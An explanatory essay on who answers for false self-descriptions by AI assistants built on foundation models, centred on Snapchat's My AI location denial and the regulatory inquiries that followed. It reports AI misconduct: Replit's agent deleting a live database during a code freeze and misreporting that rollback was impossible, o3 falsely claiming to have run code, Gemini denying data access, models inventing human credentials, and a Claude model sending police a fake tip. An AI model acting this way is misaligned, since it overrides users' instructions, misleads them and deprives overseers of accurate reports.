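# Who answers for false self-descriptions when a foundation model is wrapped by a deployer

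## The companies and instructions behind one assistant

Many of the AI assistants in shopping apps, bank websites and messaging services come from at least two companies. The provider trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that can serve as the base for many products) and supplies it to others. The deployer puts that model into a product under its own name, adding its own instructions, data feeds and interface. The result is a wrapped assistant. Such assistants sometimes make false statements about themselves, for example about what data they can see, and it is often unclear which company should answer for these statements.

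A grocery chain's app might include a shopping assistant. A user asks it, "Do you know where I am?" and it says it has no access to the user's location. The user then asks for the nearest branch that is still open, and the assistant names one four streets away. Users of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, reported much the same experience in 2023. The shopping assistant's first reply is a self-description, which is a statement by an assistant about which data it keeps or can see, what it can do, what it has done, or what it is. Several parties helped produce that reply.

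### From the question to the answer

The deployer's part starts before the user types anything. The app has asked for permission to use the phone's location, or the customer has entered a delivery address, and the chain's servers hold the result. When the customer asks a question, the deployer's software assembles the text to send to the model. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions for how the model should behave in this product, such as what name to use, which subjects to stick to and when to refuse. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the new question. The software may also fill in blanks in the system prompt from the customer's record, so that a line in a template becomes "The customer is in Leeds." It then sends everything to the provider's servers through an API, which lets one company's software use another's.

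The model's maker may then add more text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the ChatGPT maker's models should behave, says that the company may add its own messages to steer the model and that the deployer may not know about them. The model then generates a reply. In some products it can first call a tool, a separate program such as a store finder. The instructions list the available tools, and the model writes a request to one of them. The program's result enters the conversation as another message, and the model runs again on the longer text. The finished reply goes back to the deployer's software, which displays it under the chain's logo.

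Where the location sits along this path depends on the product. If the software wrote "Leeds" into the system prompt, the model's input included the city when it produced the denial. If the location goes only to the store finder, the model may receive only a list of branches. In a third design, the location stays in the deployer's database, perhaps for advertising, and never reaches the model. The denial is then accurate about the model's input but wrong about the service. The user reads the same sentence in all three cases, and probably means the service when asking what "you" know. For that user, data access includes whatever reaches the model or the systems around it, whether or not the model can tell.

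### The system prompt and its author

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of prompts from 88 commercial AI products, describes the system prompt as the main way developers turn a general model into a particular product. The system prompt applies to every user's conversations, and users do not see it. The person who wrote it, the prompt author, may be a member of the deployer's staff, a contractor or, on some platforms, another user.

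Most of the text in system prompts seems to be mundane instructions about tools, with much less about what the assistant is. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, sorted the text of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors by function. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols, 7% with memory and context, 5% with safety policy and 3% with identity and persona. These shares are rough, because most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed and the automatic sorter got only 35 of 48 test passages right.

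A single instruction can bear directly on the grocery customer's question, though. Lin and colleagues found one in a real product that begins "You must never share that a user's information is being accessed" and continues with a request to work that information subtly into replies. In 34 of the 88 products, they found at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, counting an instruction only when all three experts agreed. All but one of the products also contained instructions that protect users, often in the same prompt, but only around 60% had a protective instruction about privacy. The sample consists of leaked and voluntarily disclosed prompts, so the figures may not hold for the many assistants whose prompts remain private.

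Outsiders can rarely check what instructions an assistant was given. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reports that most model developers keep their prompts confidential and some instruct the model to refuse requests for them, while a few companies have begun to publish theirs, sometimes after public pressure. A published prompt may also be far from complete. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the additional text was about tools. In the product lines whose history they could follow, thousands of words changed from one release to the next, so a user who complains in June about an answer from March may be complaining about instructions that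 no longer exist.

Companies also reuse wording from other companies' prompts. Half of the five-word sequences in one prompt for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding tool. The sentence that states the assistant's identity is the same in both except for the name. So the person who wrote an assistant's description of itself may never have worked for the company that offers the assistant.

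### What each party controls and sees

| Party | Controls | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, default behaviour, the ranking of instructions, logging on its own servers | The text that reaches the model, and the reply | The app's permissions, the deployer's database, the user's screen |
| Deployer | Data feeds, interface, privacy notice, choice of model | Its users' data, the system prompt, the replies | The training, and any messages the provider adds |
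| Prompt author | The wording of the instructions | The prompt and the results of its own tests | Live conversations and stored data, unless the deployer grants access |
| User | The question, and the permissions on the phone | The reply and the interface | The system prompt, and most of what either company stores |

The ranking of instructions lets the provider influence conversations it never reads. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, describes a supply chain of prompts in which the model developer's instructions outrank the deployer's and the deployer's outrank the user's, and warns that this layering creates transparency and accountability problems. OpenAI's ranking has five levels, from highest to lowest: fixed rules that nobody can override in conversation, OpenAI's own messages, the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that give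 way to context. OpenAI reserves "system message" for text that it adds itself and calls the deployer's system prompt a "developer message".

OpenAI's models are honest with users by default, but a deployer can override this with an explicit instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a bot named Fred, whose developer built it on GPT-4, doesn't want users to know that, and tells the model to claim ignorance or deflect. When a user asks Fred whether it runs on GPT-4, the reply OpenAI marks as correct is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, which bind deployers and users. The deployer writes the instruction, but OpenAI has decided in advance to train its model to follow instructions of this kind, and it polices deployers separately through those policies.

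By default, OpenAI's model may tell users its identity, its capabilities and the tools available to it while keeping the text of its prompt private. OpenAI compares the prompt to a training manual that a customer-service agent uses to answer customers' questions but does not hand over to them.

Logging is the part of the provider's role that users are least likely to suspect. According to OpenAI's data-controls page for developers, the company by default keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and replies. It may keep them longer where the law requires it or where it judges this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. It does not train on this material unless the customer opts in. Approved customers can have the content left out of the logs, with some exceptions, and some API features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Data sent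 to outside tools that a deployer connects falls under those companies' retention rules. An assistant that tells a grocery shopper "this chat isn't stored anywhere" is therefore making a claim about the servers of at least two companies.

### What a model can know about its own set-up

The model has little basis for that claim. It draws on its training and on the text it receives during the conversation. The training ended before the grocery chain built its app, and the text contains what the deployer's software put there, along with anything the provider added. The retention setting is a choice in an account dashboard, and the location permission is a switch on the user's phone. The model has no access to either setting unless someone writes it into the prompt or gives the model a tool to look it up.

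OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has information about safeguards outside the model. Memory features, monitoring and policy enforcement belong to the product around it. The *Model Spec* adds that when a deployer reaches the model through the API, the model has "no way of knowing" whether there is a user separate from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees. The model may not even have the whole conversation, because ChatGPT cuts down conversations that grow too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which parts remain.

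Could a model make up for this through self-knowledge? In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested a related question, whether models can predict their own behaviour. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then asked the models to predict those rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had almost no relation to what they did (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour at least as closely as its own did. The largest models were not clearly better. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models'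 predictions about themselves mostly express a theory of AI assistants in general, with a bias in the model's own favour.

Other research has found more evidence of introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews several positive results: larger models judge fairly well whether their own answers are right, some models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, and a model that researchers had trained on insecure code could report that it writes insecure code. The disagreement between studies has little bearing on the grocery customer's question, because these experiments all concern habits and knowledge that the model acquired in training. Whether an app has permission to read a phone's location is a fact about the app, so even perfect introspection would not reveal it. It would help to give the model this information through an accurate prompt or a working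 look-up tool, or to train it to admit that it cannot tell.

The provider is responsible for supplying the last of these. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the *Model Spec* in August 2026. However, the *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully live up to it.

### One company in several roles, one role among several people

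Provider, deployer, prompt author and user are roles, and a single company can hold more than one. ChatGPT is a first-party assistant, meaning that OpenAI trains the model, runs the product and writes instructions for it. If ChatGPT misstates what it stores, there is no second company between OpenAI and the user. The model still lacks the same information, because a company's knowledge of its own servers is not automatically available to its model.

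Several parties can also share one role. ChatGPT lets outsiders build "custom GPTs", versions of the assistant with their own instructions, and OpenAI treats the people who build them as developers. The builder writes the instructions, while OpenAI supplies the model, runs the interface and holds the account data. The work is divided similarly on platforms where users create characters for other users to talk to. A hobbyist may write "you remember nothing that people tell you" in a character description to suit a story, without knowing what the platform records. A stranger who asks that character whether the conversation is private may get an answer based on the hobbyist's line, on a page that carries the platform's name, from a model that another company trained.

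Several parties may seek a remedy for a false self-description. A user who relied on it may want redress, a regulator may want the practice to stop, and a deployer that has had to pay may try to recover the money from its contractor or provider. Their complaints can also differ. They may object to the false statement, the data collection it concealed, the instruction that produced it, or a model that denies things it cannot check.

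## What a false self-description is and why assistants give them

An assistant gives a false self-description when it tells someone, as fact, something about its data, abilities, actions or identity that is untrue of the product at that moment. Whether the statement is untrue depends on how an ordinary user would understand it.

"The product" here means the whole service, not just the model's input. The grocery assistant's claim "I have no access to your location" is therefore false even if only the store finder receives the location. In that design, "I can't see your location in this chat, but the app may have it" would be true.

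A claim of ignorance can be false too, if the assistant replies "I'm not sure" when the answer is in its prompt. If an assistant has no information about storage but guesses "I don't keep this chat" and happens to be right, its self-description is not false, though guessing is a bad habit.

The definition excludes errors about the world, such as when the assistant gives the wrong closing time for a branch. A customer can discover that error by going to the branch, but has no such way to check what a company's servers hold.

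Someone writes a company's advertising claim, such as "We never track you" on the chain's website, and every visitor reads the same sentence. The assistant instead generates its sentence during a single conversation, and possibly nobody at the company sees it before the customer does. It can contradict what the company has published, as when a privacy notice lists location data and the assistant denies having any.

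Openly fictional role-play is also outside the definition, provided the user knows it is fiction. A user who asks for a ghost story narrated by a lighthouse keeper is not misled by "I have lived here for forty years." But if only the prompt author knows that the assistant is playing a part, the user has no reason to discount what it says. Even during open role-play, a user can ask a sincere question, such as whether the chat is private, and a false answer then counts as a false self-description.

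### Five kinds of false self-description

Denials of data access are the kind closest to the grocery example. A developer asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an ordinary programming question, and Gemini mentioned in its reply that the developer had previously used a tool called Alembic. According to JakaJancar, in *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, Gemini at first denied having access to personal information, but the "Show thinking" view, which displays text the model writes before it answers, showed that it had the developer's history with the tool.

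Statements about retention and confidentiality describe what the service keeps and who can read it, and an assistant can overstate or understate either. Fort Worth Weekly's *Something Like Human* (2026) reported that Paul Hebert was using ChatGPT to organise files for a legal case. After three hours of work, he had a chart with three rows. According to Brinsa's *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User*, ChatGPT then offered to move the rest to another conversation and insisted when challenged that it had the data. When Hebert asked where the data was, it replied that it didn't know what he was talking about. McGee (2025) describes the opposite problem in *The Gemini Conversational Privacy Incident*. He had deleted a Gemini chat, but a later reply included specific details from it, and Gemini gave conflicting explanations of how that happened. Each account comes from a single user.

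The best-known false statement about capability came from a coding agent made by the software company Replit. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollback as covering "any database changes". A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

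Assistants also claim actions they have not taken. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a report by the research group Transluce on tests of OpenAI's model in April 2025, found that the model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so in these tests. Asked for a large prime number, it said it had used a program to generate and check one. The number was not prime, and when the user objected, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on its own laptop. The problem seems to persist in more ordinary tasks. Workalizer's *Troubleshooting Gemini Pro*, a vendor's post relaying a complaint from a support forum, describes Gemini confirming that it had saved information that never appeared in the user's settings.

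False statements about identity or credentials include denying being an AI, naming the wrong maker, and inventing a career, which can extend to falsely claiming a professional licence. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, assigned models the role of an experienced neurosurgeon and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. Some described medical school and surgical residencies. In October 2026, outside any persona experiment, an Anthropic model posed as someone with information about an unsolved homicide and sent a bogus tip to the Philadelphia police. Viviani (2026), in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, reports that both Anthropic and the police confirmed this. The police were not using the product, so a false self-description can evidently reach people who never chose to talk to an assistant.

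### How the false statement comes about

Suppose the grocery chain's prompt contains the line "The customer is in Leeds" and the assistant still denies knowing where the customer is. The model may have learned this denial in training. Much of the text about chatbots that a model learns from describes assistants that receive no location data. Developers then train the model on example answers, and in many of those a denial is correct because the example conversation contains no personal data. The model can learn to deny knowing anything about the user instead of checking the conversation before it answers.

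A small experiment shows that a model can extend a habit of this kind beyond its training examples. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to play a guessing game by giving hints about a secret word without using it and rejecting wrong guesses. The training data contained no examples of rejecting a right guess, but the model denied right guesses too, even though its hints depended on the word. Its makers wanted a model that keeps secrets, so the result does not show how often commercial assistants acquire the habit by accident.

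Such habits can shape an answer when the prompt omits information the model needs, which can happen in two ways. The city may be missing from the model's input altogether, so the model falls back on a general idea of what assistants can do. Or the city may be there with no explanation of where it came from or whether the assistant may discuss it. Replit's case looks like the first kind. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote afterwards that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and that Replit would make it search that documentation. Fortune (2025) reported the company's other changes, which included separating test databases from live ones and adding a planning-only mode. gozmosis (2026), a personal blog, blames the same gap for Gemini's shifting claims about whether it can create a presentation. According to the blog, Google connected the model to its slide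 software differently in different products and did not tell the model which connection it had. This is an outsider's diagnosis, but it fits what users reported.

A concealing prompt works more directly. The prompt author tells the assistant not to reveal something, the model gives that instruction priority over the user's question, and the user gets a denial or an evasion. Lin and colleagues, for example, found a commercial product whose assistant was instructed to hide that it was accessing a user's information. A milder and probably more innocent instruction can also lead to a denial. A deployer who finds it unsettling when an assistant keeps bringing up a customer's home town may write "do not mention the customer's location unless it is relevant". The deployer is asking for tact, but a model that treats the instruction as a ban may deny having the location when asked outright. An outsider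 who sees only the denial cannot tell which kind of instruction led to it. Either kind could have produced the Gemini denial about Alembic.

Some false self-descriptions come from prompts that were accurate when written. In March the chain's assistant has no location data, and a developer adds "You cannot see the customer's location" so that it won't invent nearby branches. In June another team connects the delivery address. Nobody rereads the prompt, which now contains both the address and the now-false sentence. The model repeats that sentence because an explicit statement about its abilities is normally the best evidence it has. Such leftovers are likely because prompts change quickly, as Patsakis and colleagues documented, and because developers copy text from one product's prompt to another's.

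The last cause is data that the service stores where the model can't access it. A chat window, a memory feature and a server log are separate stores with separate deletion rules. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, found in OpenAI's help pages that a summary built from a conversation can survive for 30 more days after the user deletes the conversation. Google keeps what users ask Gemini to remember under a separate settings heading, "Personal context", according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Suppose a user deletes a chat and asks the assistant whether it is gone. The old messages are not in the model's context, so "yes, it's gone" is consistent with all the information it has. If the product later inserts the surviving summary into a new conversation, the assistant will use a detail it said was deleted.

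A model may also lack access to its own earlier work. Reasoning models such as o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, and Transluce noted that o3 no longer had that reasoning when the user sent the next message. If the user then asks "how did you get this number?", the model no longer has the record it would need to answer. Human programmers usually answer that question by saying they ran some code, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same reply. Whether the reply is true can also depend on the product. OpenAI's system card for o3 lists Python among its tools, and thezvi's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* adds that the model also received the date, time and location by default in ChatGPT, while developers using the API would have to add their own tools. "I ran the code" could therefore be true in one product and false in another built on the same model.

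These causes often combine, but a deployer can usually separate them by asking the question many times with the exact text the model received, changing one line at a time. If the denials stop when the deployer removes a sentence from the prompt, that sentence was at least part of the cause. If they continue despite an accurate and explicit instruction, the fault lies in training. A user or regulator who doesn't have the prompt can't run these tests.

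### What experiments have found

The most careful measurements concern identity. Diep tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, from seven companies. Each model was given six system prompts in turn. One was empty, one called the model an AI assistant, and four gave it a human profession. In every conversation Diep asked four questions about the source and limits of the model's expertise, producing 19,200 answers. Another model judged whether the tested model acknowledged being an AI in each answer. It did so in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers under the two neutral prompts, but in an average of 36.2% under the four professional ones, ranging from 24.0% for a neurosurgeon to 60.1% for a financial adviser. Model size was a poor predictor of disclosure.

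The models could describe themselves correctly, but a few words of prompt were enough to stop most of them from doing so. Diep then tested whether changing the prompt could fix this, using 12,800 further answers in the neurosurgeon role. The original prompt produced disclosure in 22.7% of answers. Adding the general instruction "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, while the more specific "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The remaining third of answers did not necessarily all disobey the instruction, because the questions asked where the expertise came from and never asked outright whether the speaker was an AI.

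Models also get their maker wrong. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason in writing before they answer, had no clear grasp of which model they were. Four reasoning models did much better. They named the right model family in 314 trials, with four confusions and two refusals, though none gave its exact model name. Those models are now old, but the weakness persists under pressure. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to unsettle a model's account of itself and recorded models claiming that another company had developed them, most often Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A likely reason is that the web contains a lot of text in which those companies' assistants introduce themselves.

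The evidence on abilities and limits is more mixed. Blandfort and Pawar found that twelve models from six laboratories could barely predict their own conduct, and that their errors consistently leaned in one direction. For behaviour that would be harmful at a high rate, the models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate they gave for AI agents in general. When asked directly how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure, they almost always denied that they would. Asking which of two situations was more likely to make them fail drew out some of the information missing from those denials. The same bias towards flattering answers may lead an assistant to deny knowing where a customer lives, since quietly having that information also sounds like something it ought not to do, although nobody in this study tested that.

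*Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a given passage. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and only four or five of the models ever named themselves. In a simpler yes-or-no version, some models claimed large numbers of passages they had not written. An assistant's claim about whether it wrote an earlier document is therefore weak evidence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models can estimate settings such as temperature, which controls how random their output is, but no more accurately for themselves than for another model. This suggests that they infer the setting from the text, as an outside reader might.

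But a model can often recognise whether it knows about a particular person or place, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that it can do this without examining its own workings. Training can also help a model judge which tasks it can do. *KnowRL* (2025) reports accuracy gains of up to 28% after a few rounds of practice. A model that knows its limits better should make fewer promises it can't keep.

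None of these experiments tested how a model answers when the user's city is in its prompt and it is asked whether it knows the city. Diep's design comes closest, because the model had access to the truth but the prompt encouraged a false answer.

### Four test cases

We can turn the grocery assistant example into four cases that each differ in one respect. In all four, the model's input includes the customer's city, Leeds. The customer asks, "Do you know where I am?" and the assistant replies, "No, I have no access to your location."

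| Case | What else the model's input contains | Immediate reason for the denial |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing about how to answer such questions | A habit from training |
| B | An instruction to conceal the location or deny having it | The model follows the instruction |
| C | An instruction to answer truthfully that the app supplies the city | The model fails to follow the instruction |
| D | A sentence from the deployer stating that the assistant cannot see locations, based on the provider's incorrect documentation | The model repeats the sentence |

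In case A, nobody wrote anything false. The provider trained a model that denies too readily, and the deployer supplied personal data without any guidance on how to talk about it. Each company can point to something the other could have done more easily. The deployer could have asked the obvious question once before launch, and the provider could have trained the model to check its input before answering.

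In Case B, an identifiable person wrote the instruction and wanted the customer not to know. That person may be an employee, a contractor or a hobbyist, and the deployer may not have read the instruction. The wording also matters. An assistant told to "say you don't know" has to say something false to comply, while one told "don't bring it up" can still answer a direct question honestly.

The deployer in case C did what one would ask of it, at least formally. The case is realistic, since even the most specific instruction in Diep's experiment left many answers without disclosure. The deployer's responsibility may depend largely on what it learned afterwards. A failure that customers have been reporting for six months is harder to excuse than a single false denial in ten thousand conversations.

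In Case D, the provider offers a location feature and documents it as sending the customer's city only to a search tool, but the feature also adds the city to the model's input, in a message the deployer cannot see. The deployer reads the documentation and writes "You cannot see the customer's location" in good faith. The model behaves as it should given its instructions, and the customer still gets a false answer. The deployer could perhaps have found the error by testing, but the documentation gave it a reason not to look.

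### Whether a machine without intent can lie

On a common philosophical account, to lie is to assert something you believe is false, intending your listener to believe it. A sceptic could argue that if a language model has no beliefs and intends nothing by its words, it cannot lie, and that calling an assistant deceptive mistakes a malfunction for wrongdoing.

Researchers disagree about whether assistants make false claims deliberately. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, requests beyond its abilities and argue that its written reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception when it claims to have finished the work. They accept that when a model writes no reasoning, it can be unclear whether a false claim comes from deliberate deception, an urge to please or simple invention. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since it may not record what produced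 the answer. Diep does not attribute intent and uses "credential fabrication" only to describe behaviour. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an account by the organisation AI Digest, covers several Claude agents that tried to send about 300 promotional emails to charities and journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements, which the account describes as errors, hallucinations or "possibly lies, depending on what you think counts".

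The sceptic may well be right about lying, but a sentence is false whenever it doesn't match the facts, whether or not there is a mind behind it. A printed train timetable can be wrong even though it has no beliefs. Similarly, when Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, the statement was false because the rollback worked.

Deception is harder to establish, because the word can mean either an intent to mislead or the effect of misleading. In the second sense, a statement deceives someone who reasonably relies on it and ends up believing something untrue. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misleads a driver in this way, and the driver can complain to the manufacturer even though the gauge has no intentions. Similarly, a customer who is falsely told "I have no access to your location" may discuss things they would otherwise have kept private. Consumer law often considers the effect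 on the customer rather than the speaker's intent.

Intent still matters for blame, and a person can have it even when the machine does not. The prompt author in case B meant the customer to believe something false and used the assistant to say it. In cases A, C and D, perhaps nobody meant to deceive the customer. The customer in Leeds reads the same sentence in every case and is equally mistaken.

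## The Snapchat chatbot that denied knowing users' location

In April 2023, My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, told users it did not know where they were and then named a restaurant nearby. The denial was much like the one given to the grocery customer in Leeds. OpenAI was the provider, and Snap, Snapchat's owner, was the deployer. The case is unusually well documented because Snap's instructions to the model became public and Snap later had to explain its data handling to a regulator.

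### The denial and the restaurant

Snap released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all users that April. Within days, people posted screenshots of contradictory answers. In one set, which drew more than a million views on Twitter, My AI told a user that it didn't know their location and then directed them to the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison (2023) covered the screenshots for Fortune in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* and got similar contradictions when they tried the chatbot themselves.

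David An, a software developer and mathematics student, asked My AI directly about his location. Each time, it replied "I do not have access to your location information" and invited him to share it. An also published the instructions that Snap had given the chatbot. They included the user's city and local time, a request to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend", and one line on how to treat the location. That line began "Do not mention the user's current location" but made an exception for when it was "particularly relevant to the dialogue".

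The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later confirmed the main points. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sent OpenAI each question along with earlier questions, the user's city, whether the user's profile gave an age between 13 and 17, and guidelines that Snap had written. Snap said it shared the city only if the user had let Snapchat access their location. The ICO blacked out the wording of the guidelines, so its decision can't be used to check the line that An published. But it does establish that Snap wrote the prompt as well as deploying the chatbot, and that the city reached the model.

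It is less clear how My AI found the restaurant. Snap told the ICO that the chatbot used the user's city or region, not their precise location, which would not be enough to identify the nearest branch. My AI may have named a branch in the right city by luck, or it may have received a suggestion from Snap Map, the app's map feature, which Snap has described as a source for its recommendations. Either way, the denial was false because the model had the user's city.

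### What the published instruction asked for

Kahn and Robison wrote that Snap "seems to have instructed" My AI to tell users it had no access to their location. But under the published line, the model only had to avoid mentioning the location unless it was relevant to the dialogue. That exception seems to cover An's question, because a user's location is plainly relevant when they ask whether the chatbot has it. A model that followed the line exactly could have answered honestly and named the city.

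The chatbot may have denied having the location because the model treated the line as a ban, because it repeated a habit from training, or because Snap gave it a further instruction that is missing from the text An published. When Snap explained the episode, it did not report testing the prompt with and without the line.

On this evidence, My AI looks closer to test case A, where nobody wrote anything false, than to case B, where the prompt author wanted the model to deceive the user, so it would be unfair to say that Snap ordered its chatbot to lie. Snap still bears considerable responsibility, because it gave the model the user's city and a reason not to mention it, but apparently no guidance on answering a direct question. Snap could probably have found the problem by asking the chatbot "Do you know where I am?" a few times during the seven weeks that subscribers used it before the general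 release in the UK.

Snap could not say that it was unaware of how My AI used location, because it had described this use in its own risk assessment before the chatbot began to deny it. Snap had written four versions of the assessment by the end of May 2023, the first dated three days before the launch to subscribers. The ICO noted that all four gave the example of a user who asks for the best Mexican food in town and gets local recommendations based partly on their city.

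OpenAI's share of the blame is harder to estimate. If the model denied knowing locations out of habit, or misread Snap's line, OpenAI's training would be at least partly responsible. But OpenAI did not write the line or choose to send the model the user's city, and no public evidence shows that it knew about the denials before users began posting them.

### Snap's replies

Snap first responded that My AI was an "experimental chatbot that learns over time and can occasionally produce incorrect answers". A spokesperson told Kahn and Robison that the chatbot might give location-based answers if the user had granted Snapchat permission, and encouraged users to report inaccurate ones through the app.

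This is a less reasonable thing to say about the location denial than about a wrong date in a history answer. An got the denial every time, and the correct answer was a fact about Snap's own product. Reporting errors is also a weak remedy, since a user who believes the denial won't know there is an error to report. People noticed this error because the chatbot went on to contradict itself.

On 26 April, five days after the Fortune article, Snap published a fuller account, *An Explainer* (2023). Snap stated that My AI collected no new location data and could use a person's location only if they had already shared it with Snapchat. When people first used the chatbot, they received a notice that it might use information they had shared with Snapchat to personalise its answers. Snap also said it had updated My AI to "clarify when it is aware of a Snapchatter's location, and when it isn't".

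Snap did not say what it had changed or concede that the earlier answers were false. The speed of the change suggests that a deployer could correct this kind of denial without waiting for the provider to train a new model. It does not show what caused the denial, because a clear new instruction can override either a tendency learned in training or an ambiguous earlier instruction.

Snap's explainer also describes a delay that could cause false answers. After someone stops sharing their location with Snapchat, Snap wrote, the change may take "a little time" to take effect in My AI. Until then, a chatbot that reports the new setting could tell a user that it has no location while it still has access to the user's old location.

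Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued that the chatbot had not lied, because it has no intentions. But she told Kahn and Robison that it was "very reasonable to expect" a conversational AI to explain its privacy settings plainly. She thought Snap's description of My AI made clear that the chatbot had city-level location data, but that Snap could have explained its data collection better. She also said companies should be open about the instructions they give their chatbots, and cautioned that asking a bot is no substitute for reading the privacy statement.

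That caution is sound advice, but it is hard for users to follow. Someone who asks the chatbot is already trying to find out what it knows, and a confident "no" gives them a reason to stop looking. A correct notice elsewhere in the app helps only users who doubt the answer enough to check it.

### The UK inquiry

The ICO investigated how Snap prepared for the launch. UK law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must explain what the company will do with the data, whether this is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how the company will reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the company must consult the ICO before it starts.

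The ICO met Snap on 20 April 2023, the day after My AI became available to all UK users, and later asked Snap for its assessment. Snap replied that the document was still changing and that it "was not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO then used its formal powers to obtain the assessment and opened an investigation in June. On 6 October it issued a preliminary notice, provisionally concluding that Snap had broken the rules on both assessment and consultation. One alleged gap in the assessment was the risk that users, especially teenagers, would not understand how the chatbot used their data. If the ICO had confirmed the notice, Snap would have had to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment.

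Snap submitted a fifth and much more detailed version on 22 November. In its final decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO found that this version met the legal requirements and that there were no grounds for an enforcement notice. It also found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. The earlier versions had all recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17, but the ICO accepted Snap's explanation that this was a mistake it had copied from one version to the next. When it announced the outcome in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO urged companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

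The ICO limited its decision to the two duties and stated that it had made no findings about Snap's wider compliance with data protection law. It did not rule on whether My AI had given users false information about their data, including by denying that it knew their location.

The ICO did, however, conclude that Snap Inc., the US parent company, was the sole controller of that data, meaning the company that decides why and how to use personal data. It had earlier thought that Snap's UK subsidiary might share this role. It described both OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied advertisements for My AI's replies, as processors, meaning companies that handle data on a controller's behalf. Under these labels, the decision to send the user's city to the model was Snap's, but the labels don't by themselves determine who answers for a false statement by the chatbot.

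### The referral to the US Justice Department

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, was checking whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement when it widened its investigation to other possible violations. On 16 January 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. In *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the FTC wrote that it had found "reason to believe" that Snap was violating the law or about to do so. That is the threshold for starting a case, and the FTC has not found that Snap broke the law.

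The complaint is not public. The FTC described it in one sentence, saying it concerned the deployment of My AI and "the allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". The complaint could cover the location denial, but nothing in the statement indicates that it does. It would be a mistake to cite the referral as an official judgment that a chatbot's false self-description is unlawful.

FTC Commissioner Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and conflicted with the First Amendment. He had not taken part in the meeting where the FTC approved the referral, and promised a detailed statement if the Justice Department filed the complaint. Because the complaint is secret and his detailed reasons are unpublished, outsiders can't assess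 either side's case.

### What Utah alleges

Utah's lawsuit is much more specific. The state filed the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* against Snap alone on 30 June 2025. Most of it concerns addictive design, drug sales and the sexual exploitation of children. Everything in it is an allegation, and the state blacked out many passages that draw on Snap's internal documents. According to KSL's *Utah sues Snapchat for 'deceptive,' addictive features, saying the app harms children*, Snap defended its safety features and argued that the suit was an attempt to get around earlier court decisions.

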